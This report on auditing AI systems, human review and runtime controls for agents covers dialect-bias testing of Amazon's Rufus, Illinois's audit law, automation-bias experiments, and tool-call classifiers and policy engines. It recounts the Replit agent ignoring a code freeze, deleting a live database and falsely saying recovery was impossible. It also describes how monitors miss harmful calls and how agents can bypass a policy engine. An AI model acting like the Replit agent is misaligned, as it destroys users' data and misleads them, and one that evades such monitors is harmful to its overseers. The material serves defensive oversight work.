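Most outside auditors don't have data like the hospital's. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke, 2025) describes a method that requires only the ability to ask a chatbot questions. The auditor collects realistic questions, rewrites them in several dialects, sends every version to the chatbot and compares the quality of the answers.

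The researchers tested Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, with questions that Amazon had published. They used Multi-VALUE, a program that applies grammatical rules recorded by linguists, to rewrite each question in Appalachian, Chicano, African American, Indian and Singaporean English. They also made versions without capitals or punctuation and versions with typing errors. In all, they entered 720 prompts by hand in Amazon's app.

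Rufus gave significantly more wrong answers to prompts in African American, Indian and Singaporean English than to the same questions in standard American English. Much of the problem came from the verb "to be", which African American and Singaporean English often omit, as in "This jacket machine washable?" When questions about a particular product contained the verb, Rufus answered 6 of 108 (6%) incorrectly. When the verb was missing, it answered 25 of 36 (69%) incorrectly, because it searched for other products instead of answering the question.

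An audit of a well-known model such as GPT-4 would have revealed little about this fault. Amazon built Rufus on its own model and connected it to the company's product catalogue, and customers use the combined system.

Rewriting text is cheaper than recruiting speakers of each dialect, but it limits what an audit can conclude. Harvey and colleagues note that their results are evidence of bias against text in a dialect, and that testing for bias against its speakers would require prompts written by those speakers. Existing text has problems too. Earlier researchers had tested models for dialect bias with a collection of paired tweets, but in over 10% of pairs, the original African American English tweet contained more swear words than its standard English translation. An auditor using these pairs could mistake a model's response to swearing for dialect bias.

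Auditors who can't send thousands of queries to a product sometimes test a copy. Harvey and colleagues built a copy of Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, by giving OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini instructions that someone claimed to have extracted from Rufus. The copy and the original agreed more than 90% of the time on whether to express uncertainty or ask for clarification. But the copy had no access to Amazon's catalogue, so the researchers could not use it to check for incorrect answers, which were the more serious problem.

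An outside auditor also can't make the company respond, though publicity sometimes does. Mökander and colleagues describe a study that found commercial software for classifying people's gender from photographs was less accurate for darker-skinned women. The suppliers quickly improved the software after the results were published.

### How many trials an audit needs

Thirty-six questions were enough to expose the fault in Rufus because it occurred so often. Rare failures are much harder to find. If a system fails at a rate p, the probability that an auditor sees no failure in n independent trials is:

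(1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose an auditor runs 300 trials and finds no failures. If the true rate were 1%, this would happen with a probability of 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. Any higher rate would make a clean result even less likely. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. A convenient approximation, the "rule of three", puts the upper limit at 3/n:

| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) |
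|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% |
| 300 | About 1% |
| 3,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | About 1 in 10,000 |

A single failure in 300 trials raises the upper limit considerably, and the auditor can only say that the failure rate is below about 1.6%.

Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice once in 10,000 conversations. An audit of 300 conversations has about a 3% chance of catching it. If the chatbot has a million conversations a year, it will give that advice about 100 times a year.

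These limits are also optimistic, because they hold only if the trials are independent and resemble real use. Twenty rewordings of one question are not twenty independent trials. An attacker keeps trying questions until one works, rather than picking them at random. A failure that occurs once in a million ordinary conversations may occur every time for somebody who has found the right prompt.

Audits based on sampling are good at measuring frequent harms that an auditor can recognise, such as wrong answers or unequal selection rates. For rare and severe harms, the auditor has to attack the system or give it the hardest cases. Finding a failure this way shows that it can happen but not how often, and a search that finds nothing is only weak evidence that the system is safe. The auditor can also examine the safeguards directly. For example, an auditor can't run enough trials to estimate how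 often an agent will delete a live database, but can check in an afternoon whether the agent's access token allows deletion.

### Audits of the largest developers

In 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require third-party audits of AI models, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July. It covers "frontier" models, the most advanced general-purpose ones. Similar laws in California and New York require large developers to disclose their safety practices but not to have an independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from companies' own reports to independent verification.

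The audit requirement applies to frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but annual audits start a year after that or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later, so there are no results yet by which to judge the requirement.

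According to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the law requires auditors to have expertise in the safety of frontier models and no financial conflicts of interest. They must assess the company's internal controls and whether it substantially complies with the law. The company must publish a summary and a redacted report, and send them to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

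This is mainly what Mökander and colleagues call a governance audit, which suits the harms the law targets. An earlier version of the bill, published by the Illinois General Assembly, defined a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Nobody can estimate how often such incidents occur by sampling, but an auditor can check whether the company tested for dangerous capabilities and followed its own rules for handling the results. The same audit probably wouldn't reveal that a hiring product built on the model rejects too many older applicants.

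California's AB 1405 deals with auditors, through a state registry. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that leading technology companies had signed a White House accord that includes outside auditing. The accord is voluntary, so a company could ignore it without breaking the law.

### Can a weak audit do harm?

In its *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026), NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, claims that there are no recognised standards, certified auditors or established methods for frontier safety audits, although companies face penalties of up to $3 million. It also objects that auditors cannot measure terms such as "meaningful human oversight".

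NetChoice is mainly concerned about the burden on companies, but the same facts also give reason to worry about the public. If the criteria are vague and the developer pays, a poor audit may produce a clean report. Customers may then trust the system more than if there had been no audit, and the developer may stop looking for faults. Mökander and colleagues, who support auditing, accept that claims to have been audited are hard to verify without clear institutions and may make harms worse.

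One reply is that standards and auditors will not appear until somebody needs them. Mökander and colleagues expect developers who submit to audits to create demand for auditors and accreditation bodies, and to encourage better methods. This is plausible, and the gap before the first Illinois audits gives the profession some time to develop. But developers can also choose the cheapest or most lenient auditor, so demand does not guarantee quality.

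A stronger reply is to publish enough for others to check the auditor. New York City's hiring law provides some evidence for this. The State Comptroller's staff could challenge the city's lenient review of employers' bias audits because those audits were public. The Illinois law also requires publication but lets companies redact the report, and heavy redaction could make a similar check impossible.

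A useful audit report would list the version of the system tested, the auditor's access and criteria, the number of trials and who paid the auditor. Buyers could then give less weight to a result based on, for example, 300 queries to last year's model. If they learn only that the system "passed an independent audit", they cannot tell whether the auditor looked for the harm that matters to them.

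## Human review of decisions and outputs

An audit can show that a system often makes mistakes, but human review is still needed to correct decisions about particular people, one case at a time. Reviewers catch some of the errors that are visible in a single case, but they also overturn correct decisions and may add their own biases. The evidence therefore supports a narrower use of human review than in the many policies that treat it as a safeguard against almost any harm from an AI system.

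### Four forms of review

| Form | What the reviewer does | Where it works best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each case | Accepts or changes every decision before it takes effect | Errors that a competent person can see in one file | With many cases, approval becomes a habit |
| Supervision | Watches a running system and steps in if something looks wrong | Faults that develop slowly enough for a person to react | People lose concentration when little happens |
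| Appeal | Looks again at a decision after the person affected objects | Unusual circumstances, and decisions that need reasons | It helps only those who appeal |
| Document check | Compares a text with its sources before anyone uses it | False statements and invented citations | It is slow, so people skip it |

If a benefits system treats an annual income of £9,600 as a monthly one, a caseworker with the payslip can see the mistake. Having a caseworker approve each case is a suitable control for errors like this.

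Some circumstances don't fit the fields on a form. A claimant may have missed three appointments because she was in hospital, but a system that records only the absences treats her like anyone else who missed them. Other decisions need reasons as well as a correct answer. An employee who faces dismissal should be able to hear the grounds and reply to them, which he can't do if he is given only a risk score of 0.62. An appeal gives both the claimant and the employee a chance to explain, but many people never appeal. If a system wrongly refuses 100 people, and 15 of them appeal and 12 have the decision corrected, 88 wrong refusals still stand.

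*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) draws on research into aviation, nuclear power and other automated work to set out what a person supervising an AI system needs. The supervisor must receive the relevant information in time, notice it among everything else on the screen, and interpret it correctly. The supervisor also needs the authority and skill to intervene, and a practical way of doing so. A supervisor who lacks any one of these cannot prevent much harm. The framework is conceptual, but a deployer can use it to find out why an existing arrangement fails.

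Gaube and colleagues accept that real-time supervision may be infeasible for systems of several interacting agents. An approval gate, which pauses an agent before a chosen action, gives the reviewer more time, but a runtime control must trigger it.

### Errors fixed and errors added

Suppose a system makes 5,000 decisions and 100 of them (2%) are wrong. Reviewers check them all, correct 60% of the errors and overturn 3% of the 4,900 right decisions. This fixes 60 errors but adds 147, so the total rises from 100 to 187.

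A reviewer who is right about 97% of the correct decisions sounds careful. The trouble is that there are 49 correct decisions for every wrong one. If e is the system's error rate and c is the share of errors that reviewers correct, review reduces the total only if the rate of wrongful overturns stays below:

e × c / (1 − e)

Here that is 0.02 × 0.6 / 0.98, or about 1.2%. The limit depends heavily on how good the system is:

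| System's error rate | Highest tolerable rate of wrongful overturns, if reviewers correct 60% of errors |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.3% |
| 2% | 1.2% |
| 10% | 6.7% |
| 20% | 15% |

Human review is therefore easiest to justify for a mediocre system. As the system improves, reviewers who once improved its results can start to make them worse, even if their own work doesn't change.

Some errors may also do more harm than others. If leaving an error in place does more than about two and a half times as much damage as overturning a right decision, the review in the example is worthwhile even though it results in more errors overall. That could easily be true of benefits, where a wrongful refusal may leave a family without rent and a wrongful payment costs the state some money. It is less likely to be true where the two errors do similar harm, as when an employer is choosing between two applicants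 for one job.

A deployer can improve the balance by choosing which cases to review. Suppose 800 of the 5,000 decisions are refusals and 60 of the 100 errors are among them. Reviewers who check only the refusals, with the same skill as before, fix 36 of those errors but wrongly overturn about 22 of the 740 correct refusals. Total errors fall from 100 to about 86. The reviewers also have six times as long for each case, which might improve their accuracy. The 40 errors among the approvals remain, so the deployer needs another way to find them, such as reviewing a random sample.

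### Automation bias and the first experiments

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its performance justifies. It leads to errors of omission, in which people fail to notice that the system is wrong, and errors of commission, in which they follow it despite evidence against it. People can also rely on an algorithm too little, ignoring good advice because they are less forgiving of its mistakes than of the same mistakes by a person.

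Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, tested how people use a risk score. They built a model from US court records that predicted whether a defendant released before trial would be arrested again or fail to appear in court. It used five facts, such as age and previous arrests, but not race. They recruited 554 members of the public online and asked each to predict the risk for 25 real defendants whose outcomes the researchers knew. All participants saw a short profile of each defendant, which included race, and some also saw the model's prediction.

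Each prediction's score was 1 − (prediction − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. A prediction of 30% for someone who committed no violation scores 1 − 0.3², or 0.91.

| Who made the prediction | Average score | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.756 | 17.7% |
| People shown the model's prediction | 0.786 | 14.8% |
| The model alone | 0.807 | 10.1% |

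Seeing the model's prediction made people more accurate, but they still did worse than the model. Fewer than a quarter of them beat it over their 25 cases, and the participants who copied its predictions did best.

Participants also used the model's predictions differently depending on the defendant's race. Green and Chen measured the model's influence as the share of the distance that people moved from the unaided prediction towards the model's. When the model predicted more risk than unaided people did, its influence was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for White ones. If unaided people put the risk at 40% and the model put it at 50%, people who saw the model's prediction would therefore put it at an average of 46.8% for a Black defendant and 45.4% for a White one. Participants also went above the model's prediction more often for Black defendants (30% of the time) than for White ones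 (22%). This was partly because people added risk for previous convictions, which the model had already included, and Black defendants had more of them on average.

Participants also could not tell when to trust the model. Their ratings of its accuracy were unrelated to its actual accuracy on their 25 cases, and participants who were more confident in their own predictions did worse.

Green and Chen, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, then tried to fix these problems by changing how people received the advice. They tested 1,156 people on court cases and 732 on loans, under six conditions. Participants did best when they made their own prediction, then saw the model's and could revise. Explaining which facts had raised or lowered the score also improved accuracy, as did filling in the model's answer in advance. Telling participants the true outcome after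 each case did not reliably improve it. Under every condition, people still failed to adjust their reliance to the model's accuracy, and racial bias remained in how they responded to the court predictions.

Better predictions don't always lead to better decisions either. Two judges may agree that a defendant has a 30% chance of missing trial, yet one releases him and the other detains him because they weigh liberty differently. Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, separated prediction from decision in an experiment with 2,140 members of the public. Seeing an algorithm's risk score improved participants' predictions but also changed how much weight they gave to risk. This increased the racial disparity in detention by 1.9% in the court cases and reduced government aid by 8.3% in decisions on home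 improvement loans. A reviewer can therefore shift a policy without making a factual mistake or noticing the change.

*Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) repeated the condition in which people predict first and then see the score, and it reproduced some of the earlier findings but not others. The model again had more influence when it raised the predicted risk of Black defendants (0.35) than when it raised that of White defendants (0.27). But unlike in the earlier work, the way participants departed from the model's predictions did not differ by defendants' race. A version that learned when to offer advice did better on accuracy and fairness combined than one that always offered it.

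The participants were not judges, who have training, a reputation and a real person in court. There is also evidence of a different failure in actual courts, where judges in Kentucky mostly ignored a risk score they had to consider from 2011. According to research that Green and Chen cite, the tool recommended immediate release without bail money for 90% of defendants, but the share released that way rose only to 35% and then fell back. Green and Chen also cite a simulated sentencing experiment with 340 judges, in which seeing a risk score made prison more likely for poorer defendants and less likely for richer ones. Experience doesn't seem to remove the problem, although some professionals override some wrong predictions.

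### From the critique of oversight rules to newer evidence

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Green argues that these policies rest on the untested assumption that people can do this job. When they can't, the requirement creates false security, and the agency and its supplier can blame the reviewer for harm that the algorithm caused.

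Green would require the agency to justify its choice in advance by showing that an algorithm suits the decision and offering evidence that the proposed form of review works. Both would then go to democratic review. This is slower than adding a review requirement to a policy, and much of the evidence against reviewers comes from short experiments with the public. But it seems right to put the burden on the agency, because it can measure how well its reviewers perform and a person who receives a wrong decision cannot.

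*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were concentrated in tasks where people chose between options, while tasks that involved creating content showed gains. Combining the two tended to help when people were better than the AI at the task and to hurt when the AI was better.

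This fits the arithmetic above. A reviewer who is worse than the system at the whole task can still help, but only by intervening rarely and in the right cases. Most of the systems in those experiments are now old. Choosing the right cases is harder with stronger systems, because they make fewer errors and each error is probably harder to spot.

Two recent studies of hiring reach different conclusions about whether reviewers correct discrimination. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compares recruiters who search for candidates themselves with recruiters who start from AI recommendations. On its measure of gender fairness, where higher is fairer, the recommendations alone scored at most 0.699. Recruiters' choices scored 0.791 when they started from the recommendations and 0.813 when they searched without them. The recruiters corrected much of the bias in the AI's recommendations, but their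 choices were still slightly less fair than when they searched themselves.

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) reports a résumé-screening experiment with 528 people and simulated AI recommendations. Without AI, or with unbiased recommendations, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one race, participants did too, in up to 90% of cases.

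One possible explanation is that the recruiters in the first study could look for other candidates, while the participants in the experiment had to choose from the résumés they were given. The strength of the AI's bias may matter too. Either way, an employer can't assume that a fair-minded recruiter will correct for a tool's bias.

### Text that nobody checked

Checking a document has the clearest standard of success of any form of review, because a cited work either exists or doesn't, but errors still get through when nobody does the check.

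In 2025 the Australian government published a report that it had agreed to pay the consultancy Deloitte about A$440,000 to produce. The report examined a computer system that penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. That October, the Associated Press reported that Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, had found that the report cited academic works that did not exist. He became suspicious when he saw that it credited a colleague with a book outside her field. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment about Robodebt, an unlawful debt-recovery scheme. Deloitte issued a corrected version, which disclosed the use of an OpenAI model, and agreed to refund its final instalment. The government department said the recommendations had not changed.

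Rudge needed only some knowledge of the field and a library catalogue to make this check, not access to the model. Anyone at Deloitte or the department could have done the same before publication.

People probably skip checking references because it takes a long time and the draft already looks finished. If a report has 140 references and each takes five minutes to look up, the check takes nearly 12 hours, and reading each source to see whether it supports the claim takes far longer. An author may also expect the editor to check, the editor may expect the client to, and the client, having paid for an expert report, may assume the references were already checked.

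Asking a model to check its own work is no substitute for human review. In a New York lawsuit in 2023, a lawyer filed a brief with invented cases after asking ChatGPT whether one of them was real and getting a yes. The judge fined him, a colleague and their firm $5,000.

After an automatic lookup has removed the references that don't exist, a named person should open each remaining source that supports an important claim, find the relevant passage and record where it is. Clients can then ask for this record.

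### Article 14 of the AI Act and Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while the systems are in use. The purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who do this must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice anomalies
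- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output
- interrupt it, for example with a stop button

Article 26 also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For most systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. These duties start in December 2027 or August 2028, along with the Act's other high-risk requirements.

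Supervision can be enough to satisfy Article 14, which does not require a person to approve every decision. The article also sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, so an organisation could meet the formal requirements even if its reviewers miss most errors.

Awareness of automation bias is a modest goal. In their first experiment, Green and Chen found that participants could generally tell how strongly the model had influenced them, but not whether that influence was justified.

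Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that nobody can show that automation bias distorted a decision without knowing what the decision should have been. That is possible when a system misreads an income, but much harder when the question is whether a hiring decision was fair. Article 14 covers fundamental rights, so in their view the reviewer must consider EU discrimination law and need not follow the provider's statistical measure of fairness. Courts have applied that law case by case and have relied less on statistics. Two careful reviewers could therefore disagree about the same applicant even if neither is influenced by automation bias.

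Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since 2018, gives rights to the person affected and is not limited to high-risk systems. People have the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way, as the refusal of a loan can. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

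Under guidance from European data protection authorities, a decision can still be "solely" automated if an employee just clicks "approve" on every case. The guidance requires meaningful involvement by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to make a contract. Article 22 may therefore still apply when a lender's staff make the final decision but almost always follow the score.

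### How to design a review that works

The first step is to set the time per case. If three reviewers each have six hours a day for review, they have 1,080 minutes in total, or two minutes per case for 540 cases. If a careful check takes 12 minutes, they can review only 90 cases a day. The organisation then has to hire more reviewers, choose which cases to review, or admit that most decisions go unreviewed. According to the Ford School's *In the Media* (2025), Green told the Financial Times that overseers often have many cases to review on a tight schedule.

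Reviewers should see the original evidence, because a summary written by the same system may omit the fact that would reveal its error. Green and Chen's results support asking reviewers for their own judgement before they see the recommendation, at least for difficult or serious cases. Reviewers should also know which facts the score already includes, so that they don't count them twice. Explanations are worth testing but are not a dependable remedy. Gaube and colleagues describe the effectiveness of explanations as restricted and add that transparency does not guarantee understanding.

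Reviewers need the authority to reject an AI system's output. According to a FedScoop article on government AI, a reviewer can satisfy a rule requiring human involvement while lacking the information, time, expertise or support to challenge the system. Productivity targets can take away authority that a job description grants. If caseworkers have to write a page to reject a recommendation but can accept it with one click, many will accept it. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring example, they found two people with formal responsibility for oversight and a risk that each would leave it to the other. One named person should be responsible for each decision.

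An organisation can estimate what share of errors its reviewers catch by planting some. A separate team prepares cases with known mistakes, adds them to the normal queue and removes them before they can affect anyone. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. If reviewers catch 30 of 50 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 60%, give or take about 14 percentage points. The planted errors should resemble real ones, including some that are hard to notice.

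This matters most for accurate systems. A law firm argues on Mondaq that when a system is right 99.7% of the time, doubting any one output can feel irrational. At that rate, a reviewer who checks 60 cases a day encounters an error about once every five or six working days. The firm dismisses memos that tell people to review carefully and recommends random checks outside the normal queue. It offers no experimental evidence, but the checks are easy to try.

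Planted errors show which mistakes reviewers miss. To find the correct outputs that reviewers wrongly overturn, the organisation should record every override, with the original output, the new decision, the reviewer's reason and the time spent. In the example of 5,000 decisions, reviewers would overturn 207, of which 147 would have been correct. A senior panel could re-examine a sample of the 207 and find within days that about seven in ten overrides were mistakes. A low override rate by itself could mean that the system is excellent or that nobody is really checking.

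Reviewers also need to maintain their own skills. An observational study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) followed doctors in Poland who had started to use AI in colonoscopies. When these doctors worked without it, they found precancerous growths in 22.4% of examinations, compared with 28.4% before the AI was introduced. The study can't rule out other causes for the drop, but it is a good reason to have reviewers decide some cases without an AI recommendation, which also gives the organisation a baseline for comparison.

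### Why a reviewer cannot see aggregate harm

None of these steps lets a reviewer detect unequal treatment from single cases. Suppose a hiring tool selects 30% of men and 24% of women. A recruiter who reviews 100 men and 100 women in a month sees it select about 30 men and 24 women. Chance alone typically produces a gap of about six points in samples of that size, so even a recruiter who kept count would have no good reason to suspect the tool. Twenty such recruiters together review 2,000 men and 2,000 women. In their pooled records, chance typically produces a gap of about 1.4 points, so a six-point gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

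Many applicants are also close to the cutoff, and a tool can decide slightly more of those cases against women without any single decision looking wrong. Green and Chen's participants had similar difficulty judging a model's fairness from individual cases. After they had assessed 25 defendants, their opinions of its fairness were not significantly related to the difference in its false positive rates for Black and White defendants.

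Gaube and colleagues therefore assign group fairness to a separate layer of oversight, in which developers or other staff examine results over days or weeks and can retrain or redesign the system. They need to see the reviewers' final decisions as well as the tool's recommendations. If the gap between groups is six points in the recommendations and nine in the final decisions, the reviewers have added three points, and replacing the tool would solve only part of the problem.

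## Controlling what a system does while it runs

PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds, too fast for a person to step in. Runtime controls can act that quickly, but they stop only the harms that somebody has described in a rule or trained a classifier to recognise. A deployer usually sets them up in the order below, so that each control leaves less for the next one to catch. The examples use an accounts agent that reads invoices and pays suppliers.

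1. Narrow permissions: the agent can create payments but cannot add a supplier.
2. Isolation: it works on a copy of the ledger until testing is over.
3. Content filter: software blocks outgoing messages that contain bank details.
4. Rule on a single action: no payment may exceed €1,000.
5. Rule on the execution path: the agent may not email outsiders after it has opened the payroll file.
6. Approval gate: the first payment to any supplier waits for a person.
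7. Log: software records every step, including the ones it refused.
8. Alarm: the finance team gets a message if payments double within an hour.
9. Stop and undo: a switch cancels the agent's credentials, and the bank holds each payment for an hour.

### Permissions and isolation

The safest starting point is "default deny", under which an agent can do only what somebody has explicitly allowed. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that extends this principle by refusing an action if the software that checks it against the rules crashes or takes too long.

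Permissions can block an action outright, since an agent without email access cannot send an email. But as Kaptein and colleagues explain, permissions usually don't depend on what the agent did earlier. An agent allowed to query the customer database and send email can use the same permissions to answer a complaint or to leak customer records.

Permissions also tend to grow. Joshi and colleagues cite an account from financial services in which firms relaxed confirmation requirements and raised limits a little at a time. Eventually a system had the powers of a high-risk deployment but was still under the rules for a cautious pilot, and nobody had decided that it should be. An expiry date on each permission would force somebody to make that decision.

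Isolation limits the damage an agent can do with the permissions it has. A sandbox, for example, gives the agent a closed environment with its own files and little or no access to the network. Sandboxes take work to maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, about the company's coding agent, notes that each new capability must be configured separately and that any task that needs network access breaks the isolation.

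The main fault in the Replit case of July 2025 was a lack of isolation. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an app with Replit's agent, which worked directly on the live database. The agent ignored his code freeze and wiped the data. It then reported that a restore was impossible, but Lemkin recovered the data himself.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, afterwards announced automatic separation of development and live databases, better restoration, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. The separation would have kept the live data out of the agent's reach. The planning mode enforces in software the code freeze that Lemkin had only requested.

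### Filters and rules on single actions

Developers built most content filters to read what people and chatbots write, but an agent can take a harmful action without using harmful words. For example, a command to send a file looks much the same whether the recipient is a colleague or a thief.

Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *ToolSafe*, measured how much this matters. They took logs from existing safety tests of agents, labelled individual tool calls as safe or unsafe, and tested how well several checkers judged each call before the agent made it. In the first of the three test sets, AgentHarm, users ask for something harmful. The other two mainly involve prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a web page, file or message that the agent reads.

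| Checker | Harmful calls caught, AgentHarm | Harmful calls caught, Agent Security Bench | Harmful calls caught, AgentDojo | Safe calls wrongly flagged, AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard (text filter) | 85% | 8% | 2% | 1% |
| Llama Guard 3 (text filter) | 81% | 15% | 22% | 4% |
| GPT-4o (general model) | 96% | 60% | 100% | 62% |
| TS-Guard (trained on tool calls) | 97% | 94% | 89% | 7% |

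The last column is a new calculation from the accuracy figures in the paper. The text filters did well when the user's request was itself harmful and badly when it was innocent. GPT-4o caught every harmful call in AgentDojo, but it also flagged about 540 of the 868 safe ones, so an agent it supervised would have finished very few tasks. TS-Guard, which the researchers trained themselves, had the best balance between catching harmful calls and allowing safe ones.

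The consequences of a click on a website can be even harder to predict. In *WebGuard*, Zheng, Liao and colleagues (2025) used trained annotators to label 4,939 actions on 193 real sites as safe, low-risk or high-risk. The leading models of the time classified fewer than 60% of them correctly. Extra training raised one small model's accuracy from 37% to 80%, and the model then caught 76% of the high-risk actions. It caught 90% of them on new sites of a familiar kind, but 67% on social and entertainment sites, which its training had not covered.

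Zheng and colleagues consider this too unreliable for high-stakes use, where even a 95% catch rate would let through one risky action in twenty. Some mistakes came from labels on the page. For example, the model treated a "Checkout" button as high-risk, though clicking it may not place an order. A deployer can avoid some of this guesswork by giving the agent a payment function instead of a browser. The software then receives the payee and amount directly, so a fixed rule can check both.

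Fixed rules suit the clearly defined conditions that score well on Koch's rubric, while a classifier can handle cases that nobody could list in advance. Anthropic's coding agent uses both. Rules allow actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, and edits inside the project folder, which the programmer can reverse. Most other actions, including system commands and web requests, go to a classifier. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, because a persuasive explanation could lead it to approve a dangerous command.

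By Anthropic's own figures, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports an 81% miss rate in a separate stress test, which used requests of varying clarity and risk.

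### Rules on execution paths

Some actions are harmful only because of what came before them. Schneider's automaton for messages sent after a file read is a simple rule of this kind. Kaptein and colleagues generalise it to a whole organisation with a function for each policy:

π(A, P, s*, Σ) → a number from 0 to 1

The number is the probability that the next action would violate the policy. The function has four inputs:

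- A is the agent's identity, including its registered purpose, owner and risk class.
- P is the path so far, meaning the steps the agent has completed in this task.
- s* is the action it proposes to take next.
- Σ (sigma) is the state of the organisation, such as which agents have opened which kinds of data.

A program called a policy engine evaluates every policy before each action and combines the results:

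v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ)

It then lets the action pass, stops the task, or pauses it to give the agent a hint or ask a person. The organisation chooses the thresholds.

Take their example of an agent that prepares a report. It reads customer records, opens the company's financial data, fetches competitors' prices from the web and emails the result to someone outside the firm. It has permission for every step. Suppose the company rates the sensitivity of its data from 0 to 4, with customer records at 2 and financial data at 3. One of the policies in the paper scores any external message by dividing the highest level the agent has touched by the top of the scale:

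| Proposed step | Highest level touched before the step | Score under this policy |
|---|---|---|
| Read customer records | 0 | 0 |
| Open financial data | 2 | 0 |
| Fetch competitors' prices | 3 | 0 |
| Email the report outside | 3 | 3/4 = 0.75 |

If the agent had used only the competitors' prices, the same email would have scored 0. A second policy discourages very long runs with a score equal to the number of completed steps divided by a maximum. With three steps completed and a maximum of 20, that score is 0.15. The combined score for the email is 1 − 0.25 × 0.85, or about 0.79, and the engine might pause the task and ask a manager.

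The manager's approval alone does not solve the problem. The sensitivity policy, as the paper defines it, does not consider approvals, so the email would still score 0.75. The company would also have to add the effect of an approval to that policy.

The comparison with other mechanisms is the most useful part of the framework:

| Mechanism | What it can enforce | What it cannot enforce |
|---|---|---|
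| Prompt | Nothing, though it makes a violation less likely | Any ban |
| Access control | A complete ban on a type of action | A ban that depends on earlier steps |
| Content filter | A ban on content it recognises in one step | A ban that depends on where the content came from |
| Human approval | A pause before a chosen action | Careful judgement, or a remedy for a violation earlier in the path |
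| Path rule | A ban that depends on earlier steps | Anything that happens outside the engine's view |

The probabilities are less convincing. In the example, 0.75 is a position on the company's sensitivity scale, and there is no reason to think three in four such emails break a rule. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that realistic probabilities would require a large collection of runs that people had checked for violations, which does not yet exist. Another problem is that the formula for v gives the chance of at least one violation only if the policies are independent. Ten policies that each return 0.1 produce a combined score of 0.65, even if all ten are triggered by the same minor concern. Kaptein and colleagues recommend running a new policy in a log-only mode first to find out how much useful work it would block.

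The engine also has to receive every action. An agent that can write and run its own code may act without going through the engine, and a long script may appear to the engine as a single step. Kaptein and colleagues therefore advise high-risk deployers to restrict code execution or confine it to a sandbox. Some systems only ask the agent to consult the engine, so the agent can skip the check. A buyer should find out whether a product works this way.

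The paper contains no experiment, and two of its three authors list an affiliation with Kyvvu, a company developing a policy engine of this kind. Joshi and colleagues, who are university researchers, provide a little independent evidence that rules outside the model are practical. Their prototype took under 10 milliseconds per decision in preliminary measurements, much less time than a language model needs to choose an action.

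Their prototype can also attach a duty to a permission. For example, an agent may install software on a company machine if it then notifies the head of security. No software can force the agent to send the notice on time, but the prototype sets a deadline and alerts somebody if the agent misses it.

### Approval gates

A gate works best when it sends reviewers few requests and shows them what led to each one. Kaptein and colleagues point out that many agents can generate more requests than people can review, and that a series of harmless-looking steps can lead to a request that seems reasonable by itself.

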